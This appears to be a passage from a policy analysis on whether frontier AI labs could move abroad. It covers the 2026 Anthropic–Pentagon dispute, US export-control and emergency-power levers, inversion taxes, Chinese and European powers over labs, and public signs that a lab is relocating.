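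That estimate can't be applied directly to frontier labs. Taken literally, it implies that doubling a contract worth $100 million a year would lead Anthropic to increase its research spending by roughly half, or billions of dollars. The estimate is an average across industries, including some where the government pays for much of the research, whereas it pays for almost none of the research in frontier AI.

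*America, Jump-Started*, by Gross and Sampat (2023), deals more directly with location. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid American companies and universities to work on radar, medicines and other urgent problems. Gross and Sampat collected all the inventions it funded and compared postwar patenting in counties and fields that had received different amounts of the money. The places with more wartime research became stronger centres of technology, with more start-ups and high-tech jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. An earlier version of the paper, summarised by the NBER (2020), an American economic research organisation, found that a doubling of OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60% to 65% higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

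According to the same summary, the growth came mainly in counties that already patented heavily in those fields before the war. On this evidence, a large defence programme for AI would probably extend San Francisco's lead, and a European one would most help existing centres such as Paris, London and Munich.

Private companies now spend more on AI than the state does. The Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing, which covers everything from missiles to submarines, was about $141 billion in 2025. Google alone may spend more than that on buildings and equipment in 2026. Defence money could still influence part of the industry, but it is unlikely to determine where the industry is located.

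### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over how the military could use the lab's AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute up to March, based on a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and spying on the American public at scale. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from adding restrictions beyond those in law.

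Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. The Associated Press reported that officials threatened to cancel the contract, to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

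Within days, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March his chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove it. OpenAI had reached its own agreement for classified systems on the day Amodei's deadline expired, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, as it announced in *Our agreement with The Department of War* (2026).

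Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes reports of the first final ruling, issued on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin, in California, accepted that the military has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. But she found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying the company due process. She permanently blocked the designation at issue in her court.

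In the second ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. instead upheld the Pentagon's other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon may therefore continue removing Claude from its systems, and its contractors may not use Claude for defence work, though they can still use it for their other business.

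On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

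### Whether the dispute held Anthropic or pushed it away

Anthropic lost most of its defence business and stayed in San Francisco. Its annualised revenue more than doubled between the end of March and the third quarter. It signed the White House Accord four days after losing in Washington, and sold shares in New York in November. If defence ties had kept the company in the United States, losing them should have made it more likely to leave, but there is little sign of that.

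The dispute did give Anthropic a reason to leave, and the export order of June 2026 added another. The Financial Times reported in April that Britain was trying to persuade Anthropic to expand in London and to list its shares there as well. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, adds that the dispute couldn't have taken this form in Europe.

Moving abroad would have worsened Anthropic's position with the Pentagon. Congress passed the 2018 law largely out of concern about foreign suppliers, such as the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, so a foreign lab would be an easier target. It would also have less protection in court. Judge Lin relied on the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it.

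Losing a supplier also inconvenienced the Pentagon. Nine days after the 180-day period ended on 2 September, it was still moving classified work off Claude and hoped to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But it could turn to other American labs. A government that can choose among several frontier labs has less reason to protect any one of them, so the political benefits of defence work are less dependable.

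Anthropic is only one case, and an unusual one, because it was growing fast enough to afford losing the contract. A smaller lab that earned half its income from the military would probably have accepted the terms. Defence work can also damage a lab's relationship with its staff. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for using AI in military operations, and Google limited its involvement. By 2026, several large technology companies were openly taking part in the programme.

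### Chatham House's case that defence money will spread AI

Bego argues that rising defence budgets could help smaller powers catch up in AI, mainly through dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian applications. When a defence ministry buys such technology from local start-ups, it becomes their first large customer. Investors and engineers then gather around those companies, and some later move into civilian AI. Silicon Valley grew partly on Cold War defence contracts.

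Governments may also accept a worse or more expensive product because no foreign power can switch it off. The paper calls this a "sovereignty premium". In 2025, the Trump administration threatened to cut Ukraine off from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Orders then rose at Eutelsat, a European competitor with a less mature network.

Chatham House gives several figures for Europe:

- EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier.
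- Venture-backed investment in dual-use AI in the EU rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025.
- At least five specialist defence-technology funds started in Europe in 2025, bringing the total to 13.
- Investment in defence technology in the United States is still about three times that in all the European members of NATO.

The growth started from a low base, and according to the paper, European start-ups still struggle to raise large sums once they are established.

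Armed forces can use AI well without a frontier lab in their country. A drone that recognises a tank runs a small model on a small chip. Ukraine has become a leader in military drones without training a frontier model, and the best-known European defence AI companies, such as Helsing in Germany and Tekever in Portugal, don't build frontier general-purpose models. When a military does need a large language model, it can adapt an open-weight one. The Chinese army has experimented with DeepSeek's models in drones, and a smaller power could do the same without a lab like DeepSeek at home.

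Chatham House partly accepts this. It distinguishes the race to build the best models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. It calls its conclusions speculative and says the military market is too small to offset what companies spend on AI in general. Its argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of where defence companies will grow than of where frontier labs will be.

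Europe has enough money to change this. Five per cent of the EU's defence spending is about €19 billion, roughly a year of Anthropic's compute spending at its mid-2026 rate. But 27 governments control that spending, and most of it goes on soldiers, equipment and ammunition. Mistral is the closest thing to a test. Its framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry, announced in January 2026, gives it a reason to stay French but doesn't supply the gigawatts of compute it would need to reach the frontier.

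### What a lab would lose by leaving its military customer

Military spending on AI varies enormously between countries, and the United States spends the most outside China. This hardly matters for a frontier lab, because even the American contracts are worth about a day's revenue. It matters more for young companies that build mainly for the armed forces.

A lab can sell ordinary software to another country's ministry from almost anywhere, provided the ministry trusts the lab's home government. Classified work is much harder to do from abroad. A lab that left the United States would have to keep an American subsidiary with security-cleared staff to do it, and the subsidiary might not be allowed to tell headquarters what it was doing.

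A lab that moved abroad would probably need years to build the same relationship with another government. Security clearance for a company and its staff can take many months, and officials need longer than that to trust a new supplier. A country without a frontier lab might move faster, since it would gain far more from the lab than the United States gains from having one more supplier.

A government can withhold defence work faster than any other input. Anthropic received a removal order ten days after meeting the defence secretary, although it had not relocated. It could easily absorb the loss because the money was small. For a lab that tried to move its work abroad, losing defence money would matter less than the Pentagon's view that frontier models are essential to national security, which gives the government a reason to stop the move.

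## Whether a government can stop a lab from leaving

The US government has strong reasons to keep its frontier labs in the country, but its ability to do so depends on how much a departing lab tries to take with it and how quickly. In a February 2026 piece for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, Anders Woodruff argued that frontier companies probably can't leave the United States even if they badly want to.

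### Woodruff's four premises

Woodruff considers a company that moves to escape the American government's leverage, perhaps because of strict regulation or a quarrel like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. Renting computing power from an American cloud company would leave that leverage in place, so the company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, including its model weights.

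His first premise is that the government would notice the move. Hundreds or thousands of people would have to plan it, and he compares the likely uproar to the reaction if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. A lab couldn't move its hardware secretly either. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, and a lab would need hundreds of such shipments to move as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A lab listed on an American stock exchange, as Anthropic now is, would also have to tell its investors before it changed its legal home.

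The second premise is that the president could block the move without asking Congress, by applying export controls to the chips and emergency economic powers to the money.

Third, a lab that abandoned its American assets would fall behind. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and the US government could press chipmakers not to supply replacements. International banks would refuse the lab's business to protect their own access to the American market. Starting again without the old weights would set the lab back a long way, and using them secretly would be risky, because a very capable model that appeared without a large training run would look suspicious. Woodruff makes an exception for a lab already extremely far ahead of its rivals.

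The last premise is that the government would be willing to stop a lab from leaving. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The Biden administration had earlier issued a rule, since rescinded, that required companies to keep at least half their compute in the country. Both parties have supported limits on chip sales abroad.

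If the premises hold, a lab's threat to leave is empty, so legislators can ignore it. Woodruff adds that blocking a departure is much easier than nationalising a lab. Courts have not let presidents seize private companies without Congress's consent since 1952, when the Supreme Court made President Truman return the country's steel mills to their owners.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Shipping a chip overseas from Houston is an export, and so is copying a controlled file to a server in London. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

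The department can act within a day by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company it needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An American lab can ship chips to Britain or Canada without a licence today, but a letter could require a single lab to get one.

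The rules on model weights are less settled. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also applied to some weights that companies produced abroad using chips made with American technology. But an exception let companies from the United States and certain allied countries send weights almost anywhere not under an arms embargo, so the rule probably wouldn't have stopped an American lab from copying its models to London. The government never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

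Today's published rules do not prohibit a lab from moving its intellectual property abroad, at least to a friendly country, so Woodruff's claim that the move would be illegal is too strong. But the government could make it illegal by sending a letter or issuing an order as soon as it learned of the plan.

The US government's main power over a lab's money and contracts is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, a president can freeze property and prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A lab moving to Britain could hardly avoid such transactions, since it would have to rent offices from British landlords and transfer assets to a British company. Anthropic already has foreign shareholders, including Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.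 Within days, a freeze could stop a lab from paying its staff, long before it ran out of chips.

### The tax cost of a new legal address

The United States taxes a company as American if it is incorporated there, wherever its managers work. A lab could therefore move its leadership and researchers to London, remain a Delaware company and avoid the rules on reincorporation. Those rules apply if it also moves legal control abroad, usually through an "inversion", in which shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a new foreign parent. Since 2004, the tax treatment of an inversion has depended mainly on how much of the new parent the old shareholders own.

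| Old shareholders' stake in the foreign parent | US tax treatment |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | Still an American company |
| 60% to just under 80% | A foreign company, but for ten years the American business can't use past losses or most credits to reduce tax on assets it transfers out |
| Less than 60% | A foreign company |

If the lab created a shell company in London, its old shareholders would own all of it, so the lab would pay tax as before. It could avoid this if at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets and income were in Britain. But only income from customers in Britain counts, and few frontier labs could earn a quarter of their revenue there.

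The other way to reduce the old shareholders' stake is to merge with a foreign company. A lab worth $1 trillion would need a partner worth more than $250 billion to bring that stake below 80%, and more than $667 billion to bring it below 60%. Few foreign companies are that large, and CFIUS could review the merger if it gave foreigners control of the lab.

If American shareholders receive more than half of the new parent, they too generally owe tax on their gains, as though they had sold their shares. A founder who paid almost nothing for shares now worth $10 billion would owe at least $2 billion without having received any cash.

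The Treasury has also tightened these rules while a deal was pending. In April 2016, two days after the Treasury published new restrictions, the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have moved its legal home to Ireland. Tax can therefore make it very expensive for a lab to change its legal address, but it does little to stop the lab from moving its work.

### The June 2026 order

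The US government has once cut foreigners off from a frontier lab's models, though the lab wasn't trying to leave. The order of 12 June 2026 covered two versions of one Anthropic model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was the public version, while a smaller group of users had Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards. Officials worried that a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, might let users find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

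Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both had demonstrated it, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

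The letter arrived on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, but kept its older models available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The government had never used these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to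 bring such remote access under export control.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The company had built its product on Fable 5, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that the government had exceeded its powers. Three days later, a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but did not restore access to Fable 5.

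On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day with tighter safeguards (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Legion then dropped its suit (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court decided whether the order was legal.

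*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, concerned export controls on computer files for 3D-printed guns. The government argued that the case had become moot because the agency being sued no longer controlled exports of the files. It first made this argument before the judge could rule on a request to suspend the controls. A lab could likewise suffer the full effect of an order that the government withdraws before a court can review it.

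The June case is good evidence for the second premise, at least while a lab is in its home country. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's label, yet it took its best models off the market within hours of receiving one letter. Some of its own researchers lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the company later made concessions to get its models back. The case also supports the premise about political will, since an administration that wanted American AI to dominate was willing to shut down one of the country's leading products. But Anthropic was already out of favour with that administration, which might treat another lab more gently.

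The government would have a stronger legal case against a lab trying to move abroad than it had in June. Copying the weights to a foreign server fits the ordinary meaning of "export" much better, so the government wouldn't need to claim that chatting with a model is an export. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers.

Nobody knows how well the same powers would work after a move. American export law applies to American technology abroad, so it could still cover the models a lab took with it. A new model that the lab trained from scratch in Britain might fall outside the law, now that the 2025 rule's controls on foreign-made weights no longer apply, though the US government could argue that the training code was American. Frontier labs release several models a year, so the old weights might hardly matter after a year or so. The US government would then have to rely on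 its power over the lab's chips, banks and American customers.

The order may also have made foreign governments more eager to host a lab. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis denies that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, but European customers lost access regardless of the motive.

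### How a lab might still get out

#### Courts and the exemption for information

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA doesn't allow a president to impose tariffs. Woodruff argues that tariffs are taxes, while stopping a lab from leaving would be an outright restriction. IEEPA's wording supports him, because it lets a president block and prohibit transactions but never mentions tariffs. A lab could still dispute whether there was a foreign threat, since the supposed emergency would be an American company's own plan. A president who blocked the move to punish the company for its opinions might also lose on free-speech grounds, as the Pentagon did in one of its two cases against Anthropic.

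IEEPA also has an exemption that matters for AI. A president can't use the law to restrict the exchange of "informational materials", such as books, films and news, in any format. In 2020 judges relied partly on this exemption to block President Trump's ban on the video app TikTok, in one case hours before it was due to start, and Congress eventually had to pass a separate law.

Research papers would probably qualify for the exemption. Model weights are a harder case because they are a file of numbers that works more like a machine than a book, and no court has ruled on them. Even if weights qualified, a lab wouldn't be free to leave, because the exemption doesn't protect chips or bank transfers, and the Export Control Reform Act, which the government used in June, is a separate law. A lab could escape export controls on its weights by publishing them, since the rules don't cover published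 technology, but then its competitors would have them too.

#### Compute abroad and gradual moves

Woodruff reports finding no good estimate of where each lab's compute is, and the locations are changing quickly. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, all in the United States. It grows 2.5-fold a year and puts half of each year's additions abroad. After two years it has 625 units, about 262 of them abroad. It could then abandon its American data centres and still have more than two and a half times the compute it started with. A rival that started with the same compute and grew as fast would have more than twice as much, so leaving would hurt the lab badly but might not destroy it.

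That calculation leaves out who owns the foreign data centres. American owners would still have to obey Washington, so the lab would need owners outside the United States, and those owners would have to get the chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept American controls on advanced chips made in foreign factories in force worldwide. The government can't repossess chips already running abroad, but it could stop their owner from buying the next generation.

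The US government could also put a lab that had become a foreign company on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Huawei joined the list in 2019, and its revenue fell by 29% in 2021. It survived and is now the largest source of new AI compute in China. But Huawei had an enormous home market, state support and time to develop its own chips. A lab that moved to London could not count on any of these.

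A gradual move has the advantage that each step looks like ordinary growth. The US government has let American labs expand in London and has supported OpenAI's plans in Abu Dhabi. Woodruff expects a backlash even against a slow departure. That seems right for the last step, because a lab can move its researchers abroad over several years but has to transfer legal control on a particular day. By then, the government would have had years to anticipate the transfer. A slow move might still be valuable because it would enable the lab to survive a break with the government, even if it never makes one.

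#### Allies and a favourable president

A friendly host might protest on the lab's behalf. Objections from allies helped end the Biden administration's chip rule, but that rule affected dozens of countries at once. Allies have had less success when Washington cared more than they did. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to obey American sanctions on Iran, but many large ones, including the French oil company Total, still left Iran because they needed the American market more than Iran's. Woodruff suggests that the government could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only a lab's leaders and denying the lab particular services, such as American cloud computing.

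The present administration has been lenient about selling chips abroad, even to China, which may suggest that it would tolerate a lab leaving. Woodruff answers that Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in America when it sells a chip, and that a government can stop selling chips later but can't easily bring back a lab. The distinction is sensible, but a president might still approve a move to a close ally in return for investment or a share of the compute, particularly if the lab's supporters had good access to the White House.

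#### Staff who leave without the company

The government has the most trouble stopping people who resign. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it, and a similar group could do the same in Paris. Woodruff accepts that people could leave with their private money but thinks their expertise wouldn't be enough to compete with American labs.

Researchers who left to start a company abroad would begin far behind. The $1.1 billion that David Silver raised for his London start-up would have covered less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026. But they could raise more if they were well known, and the American government would find it harder to justify using its powers over chips and money against a young foreign company whose founders had taken nothing with them.

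The United States has some control over what its citizens do abroad. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for Americans who helped certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some companies took their American engineers off the work within days. Applying a similar rule to an AI lab in Paris would be a much bigger step, and it wouldn't affect the many researchers in American labs who aren't American.

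In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but Woodward and Rogoyski recount how academic papers and open-source software spread it anyway, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI either. They may well be right, but a government that can't contain a technology may still be able to keep a company from leaving. Encryption ran on ordinary computers, whereas a frontier lab needs gigawatts of chips that Washington can refuse to license.

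Woodruff's conclusion is therefore strongest for a lab that tries to leave quickly, openly and with everything it owns. It is weaker for a lab that spends years building up abroad, and weakest for a group of researchers who leave with only what they know.

### What China can do to keep a lab

A Chinese lab has a stronger motive to leave than an American one, because a lab that truly became British would escape the American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. But the Chinese government can stop such a move at several points.

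China controls technology exports through a government list. In August 2020, while President Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms and several other AI technologies to the list. ByteDance then needed a licence to include its algorithm in a sale, which gave Beijing a veto. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, also covers Chinese people and organisations that supply controlled items to foreigners, much like the American rule on deemed exports.

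China could extend this to finished models fairly easily. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that with a few additions, China could use its 2023 rules on generative AI to control who receives a model and whether its weights may leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could also restrict future open-weight models, though it couldn't recall those already downloaded.

China's biggest advantage over the United States in stopping a lab from leaving is its control over people's travel, through its advice to leading researchers and its new exit restrictions. An American lab's staff could resign and start work in Toronto a few weeks later, while a Chinese lab's founders might be stopped at the airport. Companies may also restrict travel themselves. The technology publication The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

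Moving the headquarters abroad first doesn't prevent a government from intervening, as the blocked sale of Manus showed. A foreign legal address offers even less protection to a company that still works in China. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but in November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion.

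Chinese companies also have little hope that a court will suspend such a decision. An American lab can at least ask a judge to intervene, and judges have ruled against the president several times in 2026. The part of Stein-Perlman's 2021 guess about China, that large companies mostly couldn't leave, still looks correct. Founders are most likely to get out if they leave before they become important, by studying abroad and starting their companies there.

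### What Britain and the EU can do

European governments have some similar powers but less leverage. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government before they take control of many AI companies. Ministers can block the deal, attach conditions or undo it later. They can also stop transfers of technology, and in July 2022 they prevented the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

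The Act might have changed the terms on which Google bought DeepMind in 2014. It would have been little help in August 2026, when Google moved control of its AI work to California, because the move involved no purchase. Ministers could ask a future lab for an arrangement like the one they have with BAE Systems, in which the government holds a special share that limits foreign ownership and requires a British chief executive. The lab would have to agree or Parliament would have to impose the arrangement, and investors would probably pay less for the lab's shares as a result.

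Within the EU, national governments make most of these decisions. France can review a foreign takeover of Mistral, but it couldn't easily forbid Mistral from moving to Germany, because EU law gives companies the right to move between member countries. EU governments must tax the gain in value of assets that a company moves out of their country. A French lab whose software and other assets had gained €10 billion would owe about €2.5 billion at France's 25% rate. A fast-growing lab therefore has good reason to move early, before its assets have gained much value.

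The Netherlands has gone furthest in stopping a technology company from moving its operations abroad. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared the owner would shift production and know-how to China. Within days, China banned exports from Nexperia's factory there, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A European country that tried to stop a lab from leaving against Washington's wishes could face similar retaliation on a larger scale, since its data centres depend on American chip designs and often on American cloud companies.

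The Dutch government had more success by offering money. When ASML warned in 2024 that it might have to expand elsewhere, the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, ASML's home city. ASML has since gone ahead with a large new campus there. For a lab that can't find enough power or researchers, a similar offer would be more useful than a ban on leaving, though the grid connections would have to arrive faster than they usually do in Europe.

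## Signs that a lab is relocating

A government can stop a lab from leaving, or persuade it to stay, only if it notices the plan in time. A move would leave traces in company registers, property records and planning files, some of them years before the lab announced anything. But a lab that is just expanding leaves many of the same traces.

### What to watch

The most informative signs are steps that would be expensive for a lab that meant to stay. Threatening to leave costs almost nothing, and a lab may do it just to get a milder law. Moving a chief executive's family costs more, and changing a lab's legal home can cost its shareholders billions in tax. Easily reversed steps are weaker evidence, because a lab can take them just to keep its options open. The lead times below are rough estimates, counted back from the day legal control moves.

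| Sign | Public source | How early | Cost of faking it | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legal home or tax residence | Shareholder documents, annual reports, company registers | Weeks to months | Very high | With great difficulty |
| Leaders living abroad | Press, company registers | Months to a year | Moderate | Within months |
| Core researchers abroad | Model credits, professional profiles, subsidiaries' accounts | One to several years | High | Over a year or more |
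| Research job advertisements | Careers pages | Six months to a year | Almost nothing | In a day |
| Office leases | Property press, land registers | A year or more | Moderate | By subletting, perhaps at a loss |
| Largest training runs abroad | Rarely published; permits and satellite images give hints | A year or more | Very high | Within months, if the lab still has compute at home |
| Power contracts | Planning files, utility regulators | Two to four years | High | By selling the site or finding another tenant |
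| Export-licence applications | Leaks, court papers | Months | Low | By withdrawing them |
| New lead investors | Funding announcements, stock-market filings | Months | High | Only if someone buys them out |
| Closures at home | Layoff notices | About two months | Very high | Slowly, because staff scatter |
| Lost government contracts | Spending databases, court papers | Unpredictable | Hard for a lab to stage | Depends on the government |
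| Public threats to leave | Press | Any time | Almost nothing | In a day |

Reincorporation is the easiest sign to confirm. A listed American company normally needs its shareholders' approval to change its legal home, and has to send them a public document explaining the plan. A change of tax residence is easier to miss. Britain, for example, treats a foreign company as resident if its directors really run it from Britain, so a Delaware company could become tax resident there by moving its board meetings to London. Outsiders might learn of the change only from the next annual report.

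Public information about where a lab's staff work is patchy. Britain's company register gives each director's country of residence, but the person who runs a lab's main training programme may not be a director. Private British companies have nine months after the end of their financial year to file accounts, so a subsidiary's published staff numbers are often more than a year old, and they include salespeople as well as researchers. Professional profiles are more current but self-reported.

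Power contracts give the longest warning but are weak evidence of who will use the site. Plans for a large data centre are public long before it opens, but the applicant is usually a developer or hyperscaler, which may not have a tenant yet or may not name one.

American law keeps export-licence applications confidential, so analysts can't use what would otherwise be a good sign that a lab is relocating. An American lab can also currently ship chips to Britain or Canada without a licence, so analysts can't conclude anything from seeing no applications.

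California requires an employer with at least 75 staff at a site to give 60 days' notice before moving most of the site's operations 100 miles or more away. The notice comes late, but it is a reliable sign because a lab has no reason to file one unless it is really closing operations there.

A lab that loses contracts or threatens to leave may want to relocate, but neither shows that it is preparing to. Anthropic lost most of its defence business in 2026 and stayed, and OpenAI threatened to leave Europe but took back the threat within two days.

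### Telling a move from ordinary expansion

The simplest case is a sales office, which opens near customers and advertises for account managers, lawyers and support engineers. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's fifth office in Asia and the Pacific, which came with an agreement to exchange knowledge on testing models but no announced staff numbers. OpenAI's "applied AI lab" in Singapore is more substantial, with about $235 million and roughly 200 jobs. Even so, that would have paid for only about four days of Anthropic's compute in mid-2026, and applied work mostly means adapting existing models to customers' needs.

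Research hubs are harder to judge, because a lab that was leaving would build one first. One test is whether the hub could train a frontier model without the headquarters. To do that, it would need people who run very large training jobs and someone with authority over the main model. A few hundred researchers working on safety, products or a specialised model wouldn't be enough, however good they were.

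A data centre's size is a better guide to whether a lab is relocating than its owner's description, because a lab can switch a large enough site from serving customers to training. A 1-gigawatt campus in a country with few customers deserves attention even if the press release mentions only local demand.

Changes in a lab's headcount at home are usually the clearest way to tell relocation from expansion abroad. Suppose a lab has 1,000 core researchers, 100 of them in London. If London doubles to 200 while the rest of the lab grows from 900 to 1,800, London's share is still 10%, and the lab is no closer to leaving. If London doubles while the rest shrinks to 600, London's share rises to 25%. An analyst who watched only London couldn't tell the two cases apart, because London gains 100 researchers in both.

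### Thresholds and combinations

The strict definition of relocation has four parts, and each can have two thresholds, one for a warning and one for counting that part as moved. In this section, "core researchers" means the people who design, run and repair the main training runs.

| Part of the lab | Warning | Counts as moved |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | Shareholders receive a plan to change it | A foreign parent takes control |
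| Leadership | The chief executive or the head of the main model lives abroad for six months | Most of the people who decide what to train live abroad |
| Core research | A quarter is abroad, or the share rises by ten percentage points in a year | More than half is abroad |
| Main compute | A third is abroad and has foreign owners | More than half is abroad, including the site of the largest training run |

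Six months is long enough to rule out most business trips, and many countries treat a person as a tax resident after about that long. The threshold of a quarter for core research matches the share of staff a lab would need in its new country to avoid being taxed as an American company after reincorporating there, so a lab planning such a move has a reason to pass it.

The compute threshold depends on how far a lab would fall back if its home government cut off everything within reach. If a lab's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and it keeps only a fraction *f*, it returns to the level it had *t* years earlier, where

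*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a lab that kept a third of its compute would be set back about 14 months, and one that kept a tenth would be set back two and a half years. A rich lab might survive the 14-month setback, though it would be painful, so leaving starts to become possible when a lab can keep roughly a third of its compute. This calculation ignores the new chips that the government could also deny the lab.

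A single warning sign is weak evidence that a lab is relocating, because each sign has a possible innocent explanation. Warning signs in two parts of the lab within a year, together with shrinking staff or compute at home, would justify treating a move as a serious possibility. If one part has already moved and another has reached its warning level, the relocation is probably under way. A formal plan to change legal control deserves attention on its own, although a company can change its legal address without moving its work.

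Some pairs of signs are stronger evidence of relocation than others. Google struggled with having the leaders of one model on two continents, so a lab that meant to move would probably send its leaders and core researchers together. Foreign-owned compute combined with a new foreign lead investor would also be worrying, since the lab would have some means of surviving a break with its government. A sales office, a local data centre and a minority investment from the same country would not count as evidence of relocation, even though there are three of them, because they all fit a plan to sell more there.

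By these standards, the American labs' new London offices look like expansion rather than relocation, because the labs' leaders and legal control have not moved. Google DeepMind looks more like a relocation, because only its core research has not clearly moved to the United States.

### Manus: from China to Singapore and part of the way back

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. Xiao Hong founded the company behind it, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. The company was far smaller than a frontier lab and built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large training site to move. Even so, its relocation is one of the best-documented cases of an AI company moving to another country, and nearly all the signs were public.

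TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* reports that Manus registered a Singapore company as early as August 2023, under a parent in the Cayman Islands. At the time this was a weak sign of relocation, because many Chinese start-ups have foreign parent companies and stay in China.

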